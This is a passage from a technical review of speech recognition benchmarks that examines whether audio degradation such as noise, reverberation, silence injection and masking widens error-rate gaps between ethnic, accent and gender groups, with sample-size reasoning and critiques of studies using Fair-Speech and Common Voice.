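Recording more speech from the same people helps very little. Suppose the WER of each person's recordings has a standard deviation of 0.20 around that person's average. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 42 speakers per group with 10 recordings each, and 36 with 100 recordings each. More recordings can't bring the number below about 35, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

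Comparing narrower groups, such as Black women with Black men, or low-income with affluent speakers within each ethnic group, can reveal problems that are hidden in averages over broader groups, but it leaves fewer speakers in each group. Dividing the 593 people in Fair-Speech by seven ethnic groups, two genders and three income levels would leave an average of 14 in each of the 42 combinations.

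A test of degradation can get more statistical power from the same speakers because it compares each person's WER on clean and degraded audio. In the formula, s then becomes the standard deviation of the speakers' WER increases, and d the difference between the groups' average increases. If the increases caused by noise have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 40 people per group are enough to detect that noise raises one group's WER by 5 points more than another's. Detecting a 5-point gap in WER itself, with s = 0.15, would take about 140 people per group.

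## Why few robustness studies report speaker groups

Most well-known robustness tests do not report how each kind of audio degradation affects recognition accuracy for each speaker group. Yet as few as 40 speakers per group can be enough to show that noise lowers accuracy more for one group than another. Several public speech collections have that many, and software can add noise or echo to any of them.

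### What the main tests cover

In the table, a test "crosses" damage and groups if it gives results for each group under each kind or level of damage.

| Test | Does it degrade or grade the audio? | Does it label speaker groups? | Does it cross the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora-2 | Adds noise at fixed levels | Not in its standard scores | No |
| CHiME | Uses real and simulated noise, later dinner parties and meetings | Not in its standard scores | No |
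| REVERB | Uses simulated and real rooms | Not in its standard scores | No |
| Speech Robust Bench | Adds noise, echo and other damage at fixed levels | Gender, and accent in a separate set | For gender only |
| WildASR | Applies five kinds of damage | Children, older adults and accented speakers, in separate recordings | No |
| RW-Voice-EQ Bench | Sorts natural clips by background (noise or music) | 23 accents, in separate clips | No |
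| Voice of India | Grades natural recordings by estimated quality | Gender, age, income and region | No, it reports them separately |

The organizers of the three oldest tests wanted to compare recognition methods, so they broke down the standard scores by noise, place, room or distance. To get scores by speaker group, a researcher would have to find out who the speakers were and regroup the results.

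Speech Robust Bench comes closest to a crossed design. Shah and colleagues compare men and women within each category of damage, using the logarithm of the ratio of their WERs. They average over severity levels first, so the comparison cannot show how loud the noise has to be before a gap appears. They did not degrade the accented speech, which consists of Common Voice recordings with an accent label other than US English and a good score from DNSMOS, a program that predicts listeners' quality ratings. The accent results therefore show how hard these voices are to recognize in good conditions.

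WildASR has a similar limitation. Tay and colleagues degraded one set of recordings and took recordings of children, older adults and accented speakers from other collections, with 300 to 1,000 recordings per group in English and Chinese. They discarded children's recordings with a poor signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which helps to isolate the effect of a child's voice but means that WildASR doesn't measure how well systems recognize children's speech in noise.

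Separate results for degraded audio and for speaker groups cannot be combined to work out how degraded audio affects each group. Suppose noise raises adults' WER from 5% to 15%, and children have a WER of 20% in quiet. Children's WER in noise would be 30% if noise adds 10 points for everyone, but 60% if it triples everyone's errors. Finding the actual figure requires testing children in noise.

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a newer test of voice assistants for banking, covers four British accent groups and six conditions. It reports average WERs that rise from 6.0% on clean speech to 28.6% when several kinds of damage occur together. But its main comparison of conditions averages over the accents, which hides differences such as one Qwen3-ASR version's disproportionately high WER on Scottish speech.

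### Two benchmarks built from natural recordings

The speech recognition part of Hume AI's RW-Voice-EQ Bench has four separate English test sets. Ayllon and colleagues took the accented, emotional and noisy speech from online videos and the conversations from Hume's own recordings. The accent set has 230 clips, ten for each of 23 accents. Google's Gemini model assigned the accent labels, and at least three people reviewed each label and transcript. The background set has 315 clips with noise and 145 with music.

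The ten most accurate of about 40 recognizers had WERs of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English accents and 6.6% to 13.0% on accents from places where English is widely used as a second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. Their WERs were 12.5% to 19.5% on clips with background noise, but only 2.6% to 4.0% on clips with background music.

Ayllon and colleagues attribute the difference between the noise and music results to babble in the noise, which itself contains speech. That is plausible, but videos with background music may also have more careful narration and better microphones. Nobody mixed the same voices with both noise and music, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The accent set is also small, with about an hour of audio in total and less than three minutes per accent. Most importantly, the noisy clips and the accented clips are different recordings,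 so the benchmark cannot show whether noise affects a Nigerian speaker more than a Canadian one.

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 languages. The team divided India into 139 regional clusters and sampled speech from each in proportion to its population. The scoring accepts several valid spellings of a word because spelling varies widely in these languages.

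The researchers graded the recordings with DNSMOS instead of degrading them. WER rose from 15.3% in the best quarter to 25.2% in the worst for ElevenLabs Scribe, and from 13.4% to 23.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The effect of bad audio may be larger, since the team had already removed the segments with the lowest scores. In a separate analysis, recognizers did slightly better on women than on men, by 3.1 to 4.3 (presumably percentage points). People aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 45, and differences by income were small.

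With so many speakers, Bhogale and colleagues could compare men and women within each quality quarter without making new recordings. The result would still be hard to interpret, because each quarter contains different people. Many contributors used cheap smartphones and unstable connections, particularly in rural areas, so the worst quarter may contain more rural dialects as well as more noise. Average WER in this benchmark varies widely by region, from about 4% in one district to 44% in another.

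### Missing labels, small groups, laws and costs

Robustness testers usually start from recordings that have no useful group labels. LibriSpeech, the source of much of the degraded speech in published tests, gives each reader's gender but not their age, ethnicity or accent. Herron and colleagues list it among the prominent collections with too little speaker information, and Common Voice among those with unreliable labels.

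Common Voice volunteers can leave the fields for age, gender and accent empty. The English test set of a recent release has 16,398 clips. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) found only seven accent labels with at least 50 clips each. Together these labels cover 2,629 clips, or 16%. More than half of those clips have the United States label, while the Scottish and African labels have 53 clips each. The African label is also very broad. AfriSpeech-200, which the same study used, has 44 African accents with at least 50 test recordings each.

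Wrong group labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups have true WERs of 5% and 10%, and a fifth of the recordings labeled as each group come from the other, the measured WERs are 6% and 9%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 even though the recognizer makes the same errors.

Even well-labelled groups can be too small to divide further. Fair-Speech has only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. Herron and colleagues found that Whisper's WER was highest for a subgroup of Native Hawaiians, although it recognized Native Hawaiians as a whole much better than Black speakers. The researchers warn that such extreme results carry a higher risk of false conclusions.

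The law can also make it harder to report speaker groups. Herron and colleagues point out that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and cite a French law of 1978 on data processing. That law has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, so collecting ethnicity is harder but still possible. Children need particular protection, and some collections exclude them. The terms of Fair-Speech forbid users from training models to predict a speaker's ethnicity or other labels, but allow the group comparisons that a robustness study would make.

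Computing cost is a weaker explanation. Fair-Speech contains about 56 hours of audio, so running nine recognizers on the original and ten degraded versions would mean transcribing about 5,500 hours. At 100 times real time, this would take 55 hours on one graphics processor, and Ayllon and colleagues measured one Parakeet model at 411 times real time. Ginjala and colleagues' whole compression study took about 150 processor-hours. Large models and commercial services can cost much more, but a university laboratory could afford a basic crossed test.

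Older tests ignored speaker groups largely because their datasets lacked labels for them. This reason is weaker for new tests, because the labeled Fair-Speech dataset has been public since 2024 and Shah and colleagues have released scripts that can degrade any speech collection. The remaining obstacle may be mostly habit, since researchers who study noise tend to start from different datasets than those who study fairness.

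### Speech collections with speaker labels

Five of the available collections are Fair-Speech, Common Voice, Meta's Casual Conversations, a dataset from the loudspeaker manufacturer Sonos, and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL).

| Collection | Who was recorded | How | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Speech | 593 paid adults in the United States | Answers to prompts, on mobile devices | Age, gender, ethnicity, income, first language |
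| Common Voice | Volunteers in many countries | Sentences read aloud on their own devices | Age, gender and accent, all optional |
| Casual Conversations | About 3,000 paid adults in the United States | Unscripted answers on video | Age, gender, skin tone |
| Sonos | 1,038 speakers of North American English | Voice requests for music | Age, gender, dialect region, and ethnicity for a small part |
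| CORAAL | 222 African American speakers | Interviews from 1966 to 2019 | Age, gender, place, and social class for some |

In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain how they made the Fair-Speech dataset. Participants answered prompts, such as how they would search for a song or make plans with friends, instead of reading sentences aloud, because people pause differently when reading and may mispronounce unfamiliar names. They reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. The transcripts went through several rounds of checking, and a final sample had an error rate of 1.5%.

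Veliche and colleagues left out people over 65 and people who identified as non-binary because there were too few of them, and the published groups include no children. Five of the seven ethnic groups have more than 60 speakers each, which may be enough to compare how noise affects recognition of their speech.

The labels in Casual Conversations are less suited to studying speech. Participants gave their own age and gender, but annotators judged skin tone from the videos. Skin tone has no direct effect on how a voice sounds, and people with the same skin tone can have different accents.

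The Sonos data labels speakers by dialect region, which is more relevant, and Herron and colleagues credit its makers with recording everyone in the same conditions. But its "Asian" dialect category combines speakers from South and East Asia. Ethnicity is known for only a small share of the speakers, so a researcher comparing ages or regions cannot check whether it is balanced across the rest.

CORAAL has detailed information about its speakers but was not designed as a uniform test. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) lists its eight parts, which range from Detroit in 1966 to Valdosta, Georgia, in 2017–2019. Comparing these two cities also means comparing recording equipment from half a century apart. All the speakers are African American, so anyone comparing ethnic groups has to add a second collection,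 as Koenecke and colleagues did with interviews from California.

### Noise already in the recordings

Sorting existing recordings by quality and comparing the groups at each level may not separate the effect of the speaker from that of the recording, because microphones and surroundings are often related to the group. Low-income participants in Fair-Speech are more likely to have background noise or poor equipment, according to Herron and colleagues. If their WER rises more than other groups' in noisy recordings, the cause could be their voices, the kind of noise, or cheaper phones that distort speech in ways the quality score doesn't measure.

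Error rates for speaker groups are hard to compare across datasets. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compares groups only within each dataset, because differences between datasets may affect error rates more than the speakers' age, gender or ethnicity.

Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone codecs reduce the quality of women's speech more than men's. Adjusting for the quality of each call would remove part of this disadvantage from the results. That is appropriate for testing how a recognizer responds to different voices in equally good recordings, but not for measuring the service people actually get with their own phones and in their own homes.

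Adding controlled noise solves some of these problems, but the noise already in a recording still counts. Noise powers from unrelated sources add up. If the speech has a power of 1, a recording at 15 dB already contains noise with a power of 10^(−1.5), or 0.0316. Adding noise at 20 dB contributes another 0.01. The resulting SNR is

10 × log₁₀(1 / (0.0316 + 0.01)) ≈ 13.8 dB.

A recording that starts at 40 dB contains noise with a power of 0.0001, so adding the same noise brings it to almost exactly 20 dB.

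| | First recording | Second recording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNR | 15 dB | 40 dB | 25 dB |
| After adding noise at 20 dB | 13.8 dB | 20.0 dB | about 6 dB |
| After adding noise at 10 dB | 8.8 dB | 10.0 dB | 1.2 dB |
| After adding noise at 0 dB | −0.1 dB | 0.0 dB | 0.1 dB |

The tester treats both recordings the same way, but at 20 dB the first loses about 1 dB of signal-to-noise ratio and the second loses 20. If one group's recordings resemble the first and another group's resemble the second, the added noise removes most of the difference in recording quality. The gap in WER may then shrink even if the recognizer handles both groups' voices the same way. Researchers could easily mistake the smaller gap for evidence that noise makes recognition more equal.

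One remedy is to estimate the existing noise and add just enough to reach a common final SNR. For a final SNR of 10 dB, the total noise power must be 0.1 times the speech power. The first recording needs another 0.0684, or noise added at an SNR of about 11.7 dB, while the second needs almost the full amount. This works only for recordings that start above the target SNR, and it leaves the first recording with a mixture of two noises, one of them unknown. Reverberation has no equally simple correction, because the simulated reverberation is applied to speech that already contains echoes from a real room.

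### Holding other attributes fixed in Fair-Speech

Speaker groups within a single collection can also differ in makeup. Published studies disagree about whether recognizers work better for men or women. Herron and colleagues suspect that differences in method are partly responsible, and in May 2026 they used Fair-Speech to show how such differences can lead to conflicting results.

They tested Whisper medium and two versions of wav2vec 2.0. Before comparing groups, they removed recordings with an SNR below 10 dB, as well as speakers and recordings whose WERs were more than three standard deviations from the mean. The simple comparison gave some odd results. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than both younger and older adults, and men had far higher rates than women. Several groups of non-native speakers did better than average, while native speakers did slightly worse.

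Herron and colleagues then compared only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except one, for example men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, income level and first language. Across these comparisons, the average differences by age and gender were no longer significant. Only the effect of ethnicity remained, with higher error rates for Black speakers and lower error rates for white speakers across the combinations of the other attributes.

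This also helps explain the puzzle about native speakers. When the researchers separated native English speakers by ethnicity, Black native speakers had the highest WER with all three recognizers. The other native speakers did not share this disadvantage.

The gender gap probably arose in part because the Black participants included many more men than women. Statistical modelling does not correct for this unless the model includes ethnicity. Veliche and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression and still found that men's WER was 39% higher than women's. As they describe it, that regression included gender and an effect for each speaker, but not ethnicity or the other attributes.

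Ethnicity may not explain the whole gap, however. In the original results for Whisper large-v2, men had a WER of 7.9% and women 3.9%. Black speakers had a WER of 9.5%, and the other groups averaged about 4.0%. Suppose men and women of the same ethnicity were equally easy to recognize. Even if every Black participant had been a man, and not all of them were, the men's WER would have been only about 7.6%. Some difference between men and women within ethnic groups must therefore have contributed to the gap.

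Black men may have had higher error rates than Black women, and an average that gives every matched comparison similar weight could hide this. Herron and colleagues found that women fared much worse in some combinations and men fared much worse in others. Their result is good evidence against a general disadvantage for men, but it does not rule out one for particular groups of men. They also used different recognizers and removed extreme speakers, either of which could have reduced the gap between men and women.

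### Controlling for the signal-to-noise ratio

The matching in that study did not ensure equally good recordings across ethnic groups, beyond removing the noisiest ones. Ginjala and colleagues directly addressed the possibility that recording quality differed between groups in their September 2026 compression study, though they mainly wanted to know how shrinking Whisper to fit on small devices affects different speakers. In one case, removing half the weights of large-v3 raised the WER in Fair-Speech by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers.

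Researchers estimated the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of every Fair-Speech recording to check whether recording quality explained the ethnic differences in word error rate (WER). They fitted a straight line to the relationship between SNR and WER, then compared the groups after removing the part of each error rate that the line predicted. Ethnic differences remained statistically significant in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision they tested. The adjustment increased the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest in every combination, by 4.7% to 32.3%, with an average of 15.0%.

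The uncompressed large-v3 model had a WER of 9.8% for Black speakers and 3.3% for Asian speakers, a ratio of 3.0. A 15% increase would raise the ratio to about 3.4. The researchers conclude that the unadjusted figures slightly understate the disparity. This would be right if the groups with low error rates had noisier recordings, because the noise would then hide part of their advantage.

A ratio can also grow through arithmetic alone. If the adjustment estimates each group's WER at a higher SNR, it lowers all the rates. Subtracting 0.6 points from both 9.8% and 3.3% gives 9.2% and 2.7%, which raises the ratio by 15% although the difference between the groups is unchanged. Ginjala and colleagues do not state the SNR to which their adjusted rates refer. The study therefore gives good evidence that SNR does not account for the ethnicity gap, but weaker evidence that the true gap is larger.

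The straight line is another simplification, because WER rarely changes linearly with SNR. It may correct too much for noise at some levels and too little at others. If noise and ethnicity are correlated, fitting the line before comparing the groups can also attribute part of the effect of ethnicity to noise. A single regression with a curved term for SNR and a term for each group would avoid most of these problems.

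Even a perfect SNR estimate would miss much of what makes a recording hard to recognize. Ginjala and colleagues mention reverberation and non-linear distortion, such as clipping when someone speaks too close to a microphone. A telephone codec that removes high frequencies can make "s" and "f" hard to distinguish without adding any noise. The SNR also doesn't reflect the type of noise.

Estimates of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can also be wrong. The software has to estimate the noise from the finished recording, often using the pauses between words. Echoes that continue into a pause can look like noise. Many phones also suppress background sound automatically, which can leave the pauses almost silent but distort the speech, so a damaged recording gets a high estimated SNR.

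During review, someone proposed repeating the check with DNSMOS, which would respond to some of these other kinds of damage, but Ginjala and colleagues had not completed this by publication. Recording all the groups with the same equipment in the same room would be more convincing, because no statistical adjustment would be needed.

Herron and colleagues suggest synthetic voices as another option, since software can generate the same sentence in different accents without background noise. Tay and colleagues are sceptical of using synthetic speech in robustness tests. It lacks many of the hesitations and unsteady sounds of real speakers, and they found that it can make recognizers look considerably more reliable than they are.

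## Whether degradation widens gaps between speaker groups

A tester can degrade recordings that are already labeled by speaker group and compare how much accuracy each group loses. Ginjala and colleagues did this with nine recognizers in April 2026. Their study provides by far the most detailed evidence on whether worse sound widens the gaps between groups.

### Nine recognizers under twelve conditions

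The team used about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech, grouped mainly by ethnicity, and about 16,400 from Common Voice, where six accent groups had at least 50 recordings each. It damaged every recording in four ways, at three levels each:

| Damage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Noise from MUSAN | Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20, 10 and 0 dB |
| Simulated or measured rooms | Reverberation time (RT60) of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds |
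| Silence injection | 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording's length, inserted at a random position |
| Chunk masking | 10%, 20% and 30% of the audio set to zero, in several pieces |

Nine recognizers, twelve conditions and two collections make 216 runs. The decoding settings were the same as for the original recordings.

On Fair-Speech, reverberation increased errors the least. At an RT60 of 1.0 seconds, the word error rate (WER) of the larger Qwen3-ASR model rose from 4.7% to 5.0%, that of Whisper large-v3 from 7.8% to 8.4%, and that of wav2vec 2.0 from 32.2% to 35.0%. Noise as loud as the speech raised Qwen3-ASR's WER to 7.4% and Whisper large-v3's to 12.1%. In Speech Robust Bench, reverberation caused more errors than noise, but the two tests used different levels of each.

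Silence injection hardly affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but the error rates of Whisper and Granite rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. Masking was the worst of the four for every recognizer:

| Recognizer | Clean WER | WER with 30% masked | Inserted words with 30% masked | Share of these in repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 32.2% | 58.9% | not given | under 2% |
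| Whisper small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Qwen3-ASR, larger model | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Granite, 2 billion parameters | 9.0% | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Granite, 8 billion parameters | 8.0% | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% |

Whisper small inserted 38 times as many words as Qwen3-ASR. Part of this difference comes from the output limits. Whisper could output up to 440 tokens per recording, while the recognizers with a large language model (LLM) could output only 256, so a repetition loop could run longer in Whisper. About 44,500 of Whisper small's inserted words were repetitions. At no more than 440 words per recording, they must come from at least 100 recordings, or 0.4% of the collection.

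Ginjala and colleagues attribute the loops in LLM-based systems to how strongly each system compresses the audio before it reaches the LLM. They class the compression as low in Qwen3-ASR, medium in Canary-Qwen and high in Granite, and the share of repetitions rises in that order. But according to their developers, Qwen3-ASR passes on 12.5 vectors per second and Granite 10, a small difference. The systems also have different training data, adapters and language models, and any of these could matter more.

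### Ethnic groups in Fair-Speech

With 30% of the audio masked, the ratio of the highest ethnic-group WER to the lowest shrank for all nine recognizers. The gap amplification ratio, which is below 1 when that ratio shrinks, ranged from 0.36 to 0.79.

Noise at 0 dB had a similar but weaker effect. The amplification ratio was between 0.59 and 0.97 for most recognizers, but 1.12 for the larger Granite model. Under strong reverberation, the ratio was slightly above 1 for four recognizers: 1.13 for Whisper large-v3, 1.12 for Whisper medium, and 1.11 and 1.09 for the two Granite models.

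Changes of about 10% could easily be chance. Ginjala and colleagues publish confidence intervals for the groups' clean WERs but not for the amplification ratios, and they compute them by resampling recordings rather than speakers. This matters a good deal in Fair-Speech, where Veliche and colleagues list 749 recordings from only 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers, and 969 from 22 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. If two recordings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, an interval for groups like these should be about three times as wide as resampling recordings suggests. The larger Granite model had its lowest clean WER on the Pacific Islander group, so its clean ratio depends on those 22 people.

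Fair-Speech participants answered prompts in their own words, but Ginjala and colleagues also mistakenly write that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out differences in vocabulary. This mistake weakens their comparison of clean error rates between groups. It doesn't affect the comparison between a group's clean and degraded recordings, which contain the same words.

### Does a smaller ratio mean fairer recognition?

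It is tempting to read the masking result as good news. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Severe masking shrinks the ratio between the groups' error rates.
2. That ratio measures how unequally a recognizer treats the groups.
3. A recognizer that treats groups less unequally is fairer.
4. So severe masking makes recognition fairer.

Ginjala and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They call the shrinkage paradoxical and compare it to the "low-accuracy parity" of wav2vec 2.0, which has a small ratio because it transcribes everyone's speech badly. But they also call degradation an "equalizer", and a reader who saw only the amplification ratios might well accept the argument.

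The observation about ratios is solid, since it holds for all nine recognizers. The trouble starts with treating the ratio as a measure of unequal treatment. Suppose that masking destroys the same share d of the words that a recognizer would otherwise get right, whoever is speaking. Each group's WER then becomes

WER after = d + (1 − d) × WER before.

For the larger Qwen3-ASR model, the overall rise from 4.7% to 33.9% corresponds to a d of about 31%. Applied equally to its highest and lowest ethnic-group WERs, this gives:

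| | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio of errors | Ratio of correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.03 | 0.94 |
| After equal damage | 36.5% | 32.5% | 3.9 points | 1.12 | 0.94 |

The gap amplification ratio is 0.37, even though the masking treated both groups identically by construction. For the other six recognizers in the masking table, the ratio ranges from 0.28 for Whisper small to 0.74 for wav2vec 2.0. Ginjala and colleagues measured 0.36 to 0.79 across their nine recognizers. Most of the shrinkage in the gap is therefore what one would expect from damage applied identically to all speakers.

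The last column shows that Black speakers got 94% as many words right as white speakers both before and after the masking. Whether inequality has fallen therefore depends on whether one compares wrong words or right words, and there is no obvious reason to prefer comparing wrong words.

The ratio between groups' WERs can shrink while the difference grows, and the published figures show that this happened for Whisper small under masking. On clean speech its ratio was 4.04 (18.6% against 4.6%, a difference of 14 points). No recognizer had an amplification ratio below 0.36, so its ratio under masking was at least 1.45. The worst-served group's WER under masking was at least the overall 57.8%. If it was exactly 57.8%, the best-served group's was at most 39.8%, a difference of at least 18 points, and a higher WER for the worst-served group would make the minimum difference larger.

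For wav2vec 2.0, the same reasoning shows a smaller difference under masking. Its ratio was at most 1.25, so at an overall WER of 58.9% the difference was at most 14.7 points, slightly less than the 15.3 points on clean speech. The other recognizer also had a smaller ratio under masking, but not a smaller difference.

It is also doubtful that less inequality means more fairness. With 30% of the audio masked, transcripts are worse for Black speakers and for everyone else, so nobody has gained. In the Qwen3-ASR example, masking didn't improve Black speakers' relative standing either, because the relative number of correct words stayed the same. Relative standing may be what matters in some uses, such as when an employer ranks applicants by automatic transcripts of their interviews.

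When the overall error rate has risen steeply, an amplification ratio below 1 is little evidence of whether masking harms fairness. It is more informative to compare the share of previously correct words that each group lost, which readers can calculate wherever each group's WERs before and after masking are available.

### Accents in noise

Noise seems to have widened some accent gaps in Common Voice, even when measured by the max/min ratio. The clearest case is the larger Qwen3-ASR model, which had the smallest accent ratio of the nine recognizers on clean speech. Its ratio rose by a factor of 1.63, from 1.82 to 2.96, at an SNR of 10 dB. Canary-Qwen's rose by a factor of 1.39 at 0 dB.

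| Accent | Recordings | Clean WER | WER at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| English (England) | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| United States | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% |

The rise in the WER ratio from 1.82 to 2.96 overstates how much noise widened the gap, because the clean ratio compares African with Australian speakers and the noisy ratio compares African with Canadian speakers. Using the African and Australian speakers in both conditions gives a noisy ratio of 2.6. The Canadian WER also fell when the team added noise, which is hard to explain except as chance, and this fall by itself raises the noisy ratio.

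Both groups are small. The published insertion rates imply about 520 reference words in the 51 African recordings and about 950 in the 99 Canadian ones, so the changes from clean to noisy audio amount to about 18 more errors for African speakers and 7 fewer for Canadians. The 95% interval for the African group's clean WER is 4.8% to 12.4%, which includes the group's noisy WER of 11.5%.

Comparing the two largest groups, Indian and US speakers, makes more sense. From clean speech to 10 dB, the ratio of Indian to US error rates rose from 1.34 to 1.53, and the difference rose from 2.0 to 3.9 points. In noise, the recognizer lost 3.8% of the words it had previously got right for Indian speakers and 1.7% for US speakers. All three measures show the gap widening. The recognizer made about 180 more errors on Indian speakers in noise, too many to come from one or two odd recordings.

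This effect is probably real but modest. However, Ginjala and colleagues give no interval for the change, and if the Indian speakers' recordings were noisier to begin with, their final SNR was slightly lower than the US speakers'.

Severe masking also shrank the ratios for accents. The amplification ratios at 30% masking were between 0.32 and 0.99, and the equal-damage calculation applies here too.

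### Silence and a handful of loops

Silence injection had the largest effect. Adding silence equal to 25% of each recording's length raised Whisper small's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15.0, an amplification of 4.64. The WER for African speakers rose 4.2-fold, from about 20% to about 85%, while the Canadian rate barely changed. With 50% or 75% silence, the amplification fell back to about 1.1.

No speech was missing from these recordings, so something else must explain the extra errors. During silence, the decoder has nothing to transcribe and can get stuck repeating a phrase until it reaches the limit of 440 tokens. The silence seems to have added many more words this way for some accents than for others.

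A single recording whose transcript got stuck in a loop could account for the whole rise in error rate from 20% to 85%. The group's recordings contain only about 520 words, so the rise amounts to about 340 extra errors. Ginjala and colleagues inserted the silence at a random position, and a different position might have avoided that loop and set one off in a Canadian recording instead. Chance placement would also explain why doubling and tripling the silence had so little effect. This explanation is simpler than the one they suggest, a threshold at which mild silence sets off loops for particular accents.

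The results for Whisper large-v3 with 75% silence are available for every accent. Subtracting the insertions from the WER leaves the substitutions and deletions:

| Accent | WER, clean → silence | Insertions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 13.0% → 13.6% | 3.6% → 2.9% | 9.4% → 10.7% |
| Australian | 5.2% → 7.1% | 0.9% → 1.2% | 4.3% → 5.9% |
| Canadian | 3.6% → 4.1% | 0.5% → 0.6% | 3.1% → 3.5% |
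| English (England) | 7.7% → 30.4% | 0.8% → 22.1% | 6.9% → 8.3% |
| Indian | 19.2% → 14.5% | 9.6% → 2.6% | 9.6% → 11.9% |
| United States | 7.5% → 11.3% | 1.0% → 3.6% | 6.5% → 7.7% |

WER quadrupled for speakers from England and fell by a quarter for Indian speakers. The group with the highest WER therefore changed, and the max/min ratio rose from 5.38 to 7.45. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the silence disrupted whatever had made Whisper hallucinate on Indian accents, and that damage redistributes a decoder's bias between groups instead of simply increasing it.

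The last column varies much less. Errors other than insertions rose in every group, by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and rose most for Indian speakers, the group that seemed to benefit, so insertions account for the whole reversal.

The rise in insertions on the recordings from England could come from very few of them. The 381 recordings contain roughly 3,800 words, so the rise is about 800 words, and two or three repetition loops would be enough to produce it. On the clean Indian recordings, Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 words, against 79 for Whisper medium. The 95% interval for large-v3's WER on those recordings runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, even though there are 511 of them. Since the average varies so widely under resampling, it must depend on very few recordings.

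The loops still matter, because a dictated message transcribed as the same phrase a hundred times is useless to the speaker, and unfamiliar accents quite possibly make loops more likely. But WER is a poor way to test this, because one loop can outweigh hundreds of ordinary recordings. It would be better to count the recordings that loop in each group and to repeat the test with the silence in several random positions. Capping each recording's error at 100% would also help.

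### Men and women, English and Spanish

In Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues found that the direction of the gender gap depends on the dataset. On average, recognizers did worse for women on LibriSpeech and on Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and the AMI meetings. Canary had the largest differences, on the Spanish audiobooks.

Whether men or women are at a disadvantage varies by dataset, so the gap probably has more to do with the people recorded in each dataset than with women's or men's voices. Liu and colleagues' regression found no significant gender gap on LibriSpeech. The gap also varied by dataset in Ginjala and colleagues' results on clean audio, where the larger Qwen3-ASR model had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech, but 8.0% for both on Common Voice.

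The log ratio that Shah and colleagues use also measures the gap on degraded speech without comparing it to the gap on clean speech. If a recognizer's WER is already higher for women than for men on a collection's clean recordings, it will usually be higher for women on the noisy ones too, and the recognizer will look less robust for women even if noise affects both groups equally.

Adversarial perturbations, which are designed to cause errors, raised Whisper large-v2's WER on LibriSpeech much more for women than for men. Shah and colleagues offer no explanation for this difference, which surprised them because the perturbations do not target any particular frequency range. Such attacks are also very different from ordinary poor audio.

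The comparison of languages is more consistent. Whisper lost less accuracy on English than on Spanish under almost every kind of damage. Canary and MMS, a multilingual recognizer from Meta, lost similar amounts in some categories. These are the increases in error after Shah and colleagues adjusted them for the loss of sound quality:

| Recognizer | Noise, English | Noise, Spanish | Rooms and echo, English | Rooms and echo, Spanish |
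|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Canary | 4.4 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 36.3 |
| Whisper base | 8.7 | 43.1 | 17.9 | 58.1 |

According to the study's text, the difference between the two languages in noise and reverberation is much greater for Whisper large-v2 than for Canary. This refers to the unadjusted increases. After adjustment for sound quality, the difference is greater for Canary, so which recognizer treats the languages more equally depends on whether the figures are adjusted.

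Differences in readers, texts and training data may explain part of the gap between the languages. People who use these systems in Spanish still experience the gap, but it is not evidence of how noise affects different speakers of the same language.

### Smaller tests of accents

Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded 3.9 hours of talk about research papers in language technology by speakers with Australian, Indian and Chinese accents. They then added white noise and tested OpenAI's Whisper service, Microsoft's Phi-4 and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that keeps fillers such as "um". The arrows lead from the original recordings to the noisy ones:

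| Recognizer | Australian | Indian | Chinese | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper service | 18.2% → 22.5% | 9.6% → 14.7% | 15.0% → 21.1% | 1.90 → 1.54 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 14.1% | 9.0% → 11.0% | 8.6% → 15.0% | 1.04 → 1.37 |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 10.9% | 4.1% → 9.5% | 4.4% → 27.7% | 1.25 → 2.91 |

The ratio grew for two recognizers and shrank for the third. CrisperWhisper's WER on Chinese-accented speech increased more than sixfold, but each accent had only one speaker, so the effect of accent can't be separated from the effects of that person's voice, pace or microphone. Experience may matter too, since the Indian speaker is a lecturer who has presumably explained such papers many times.

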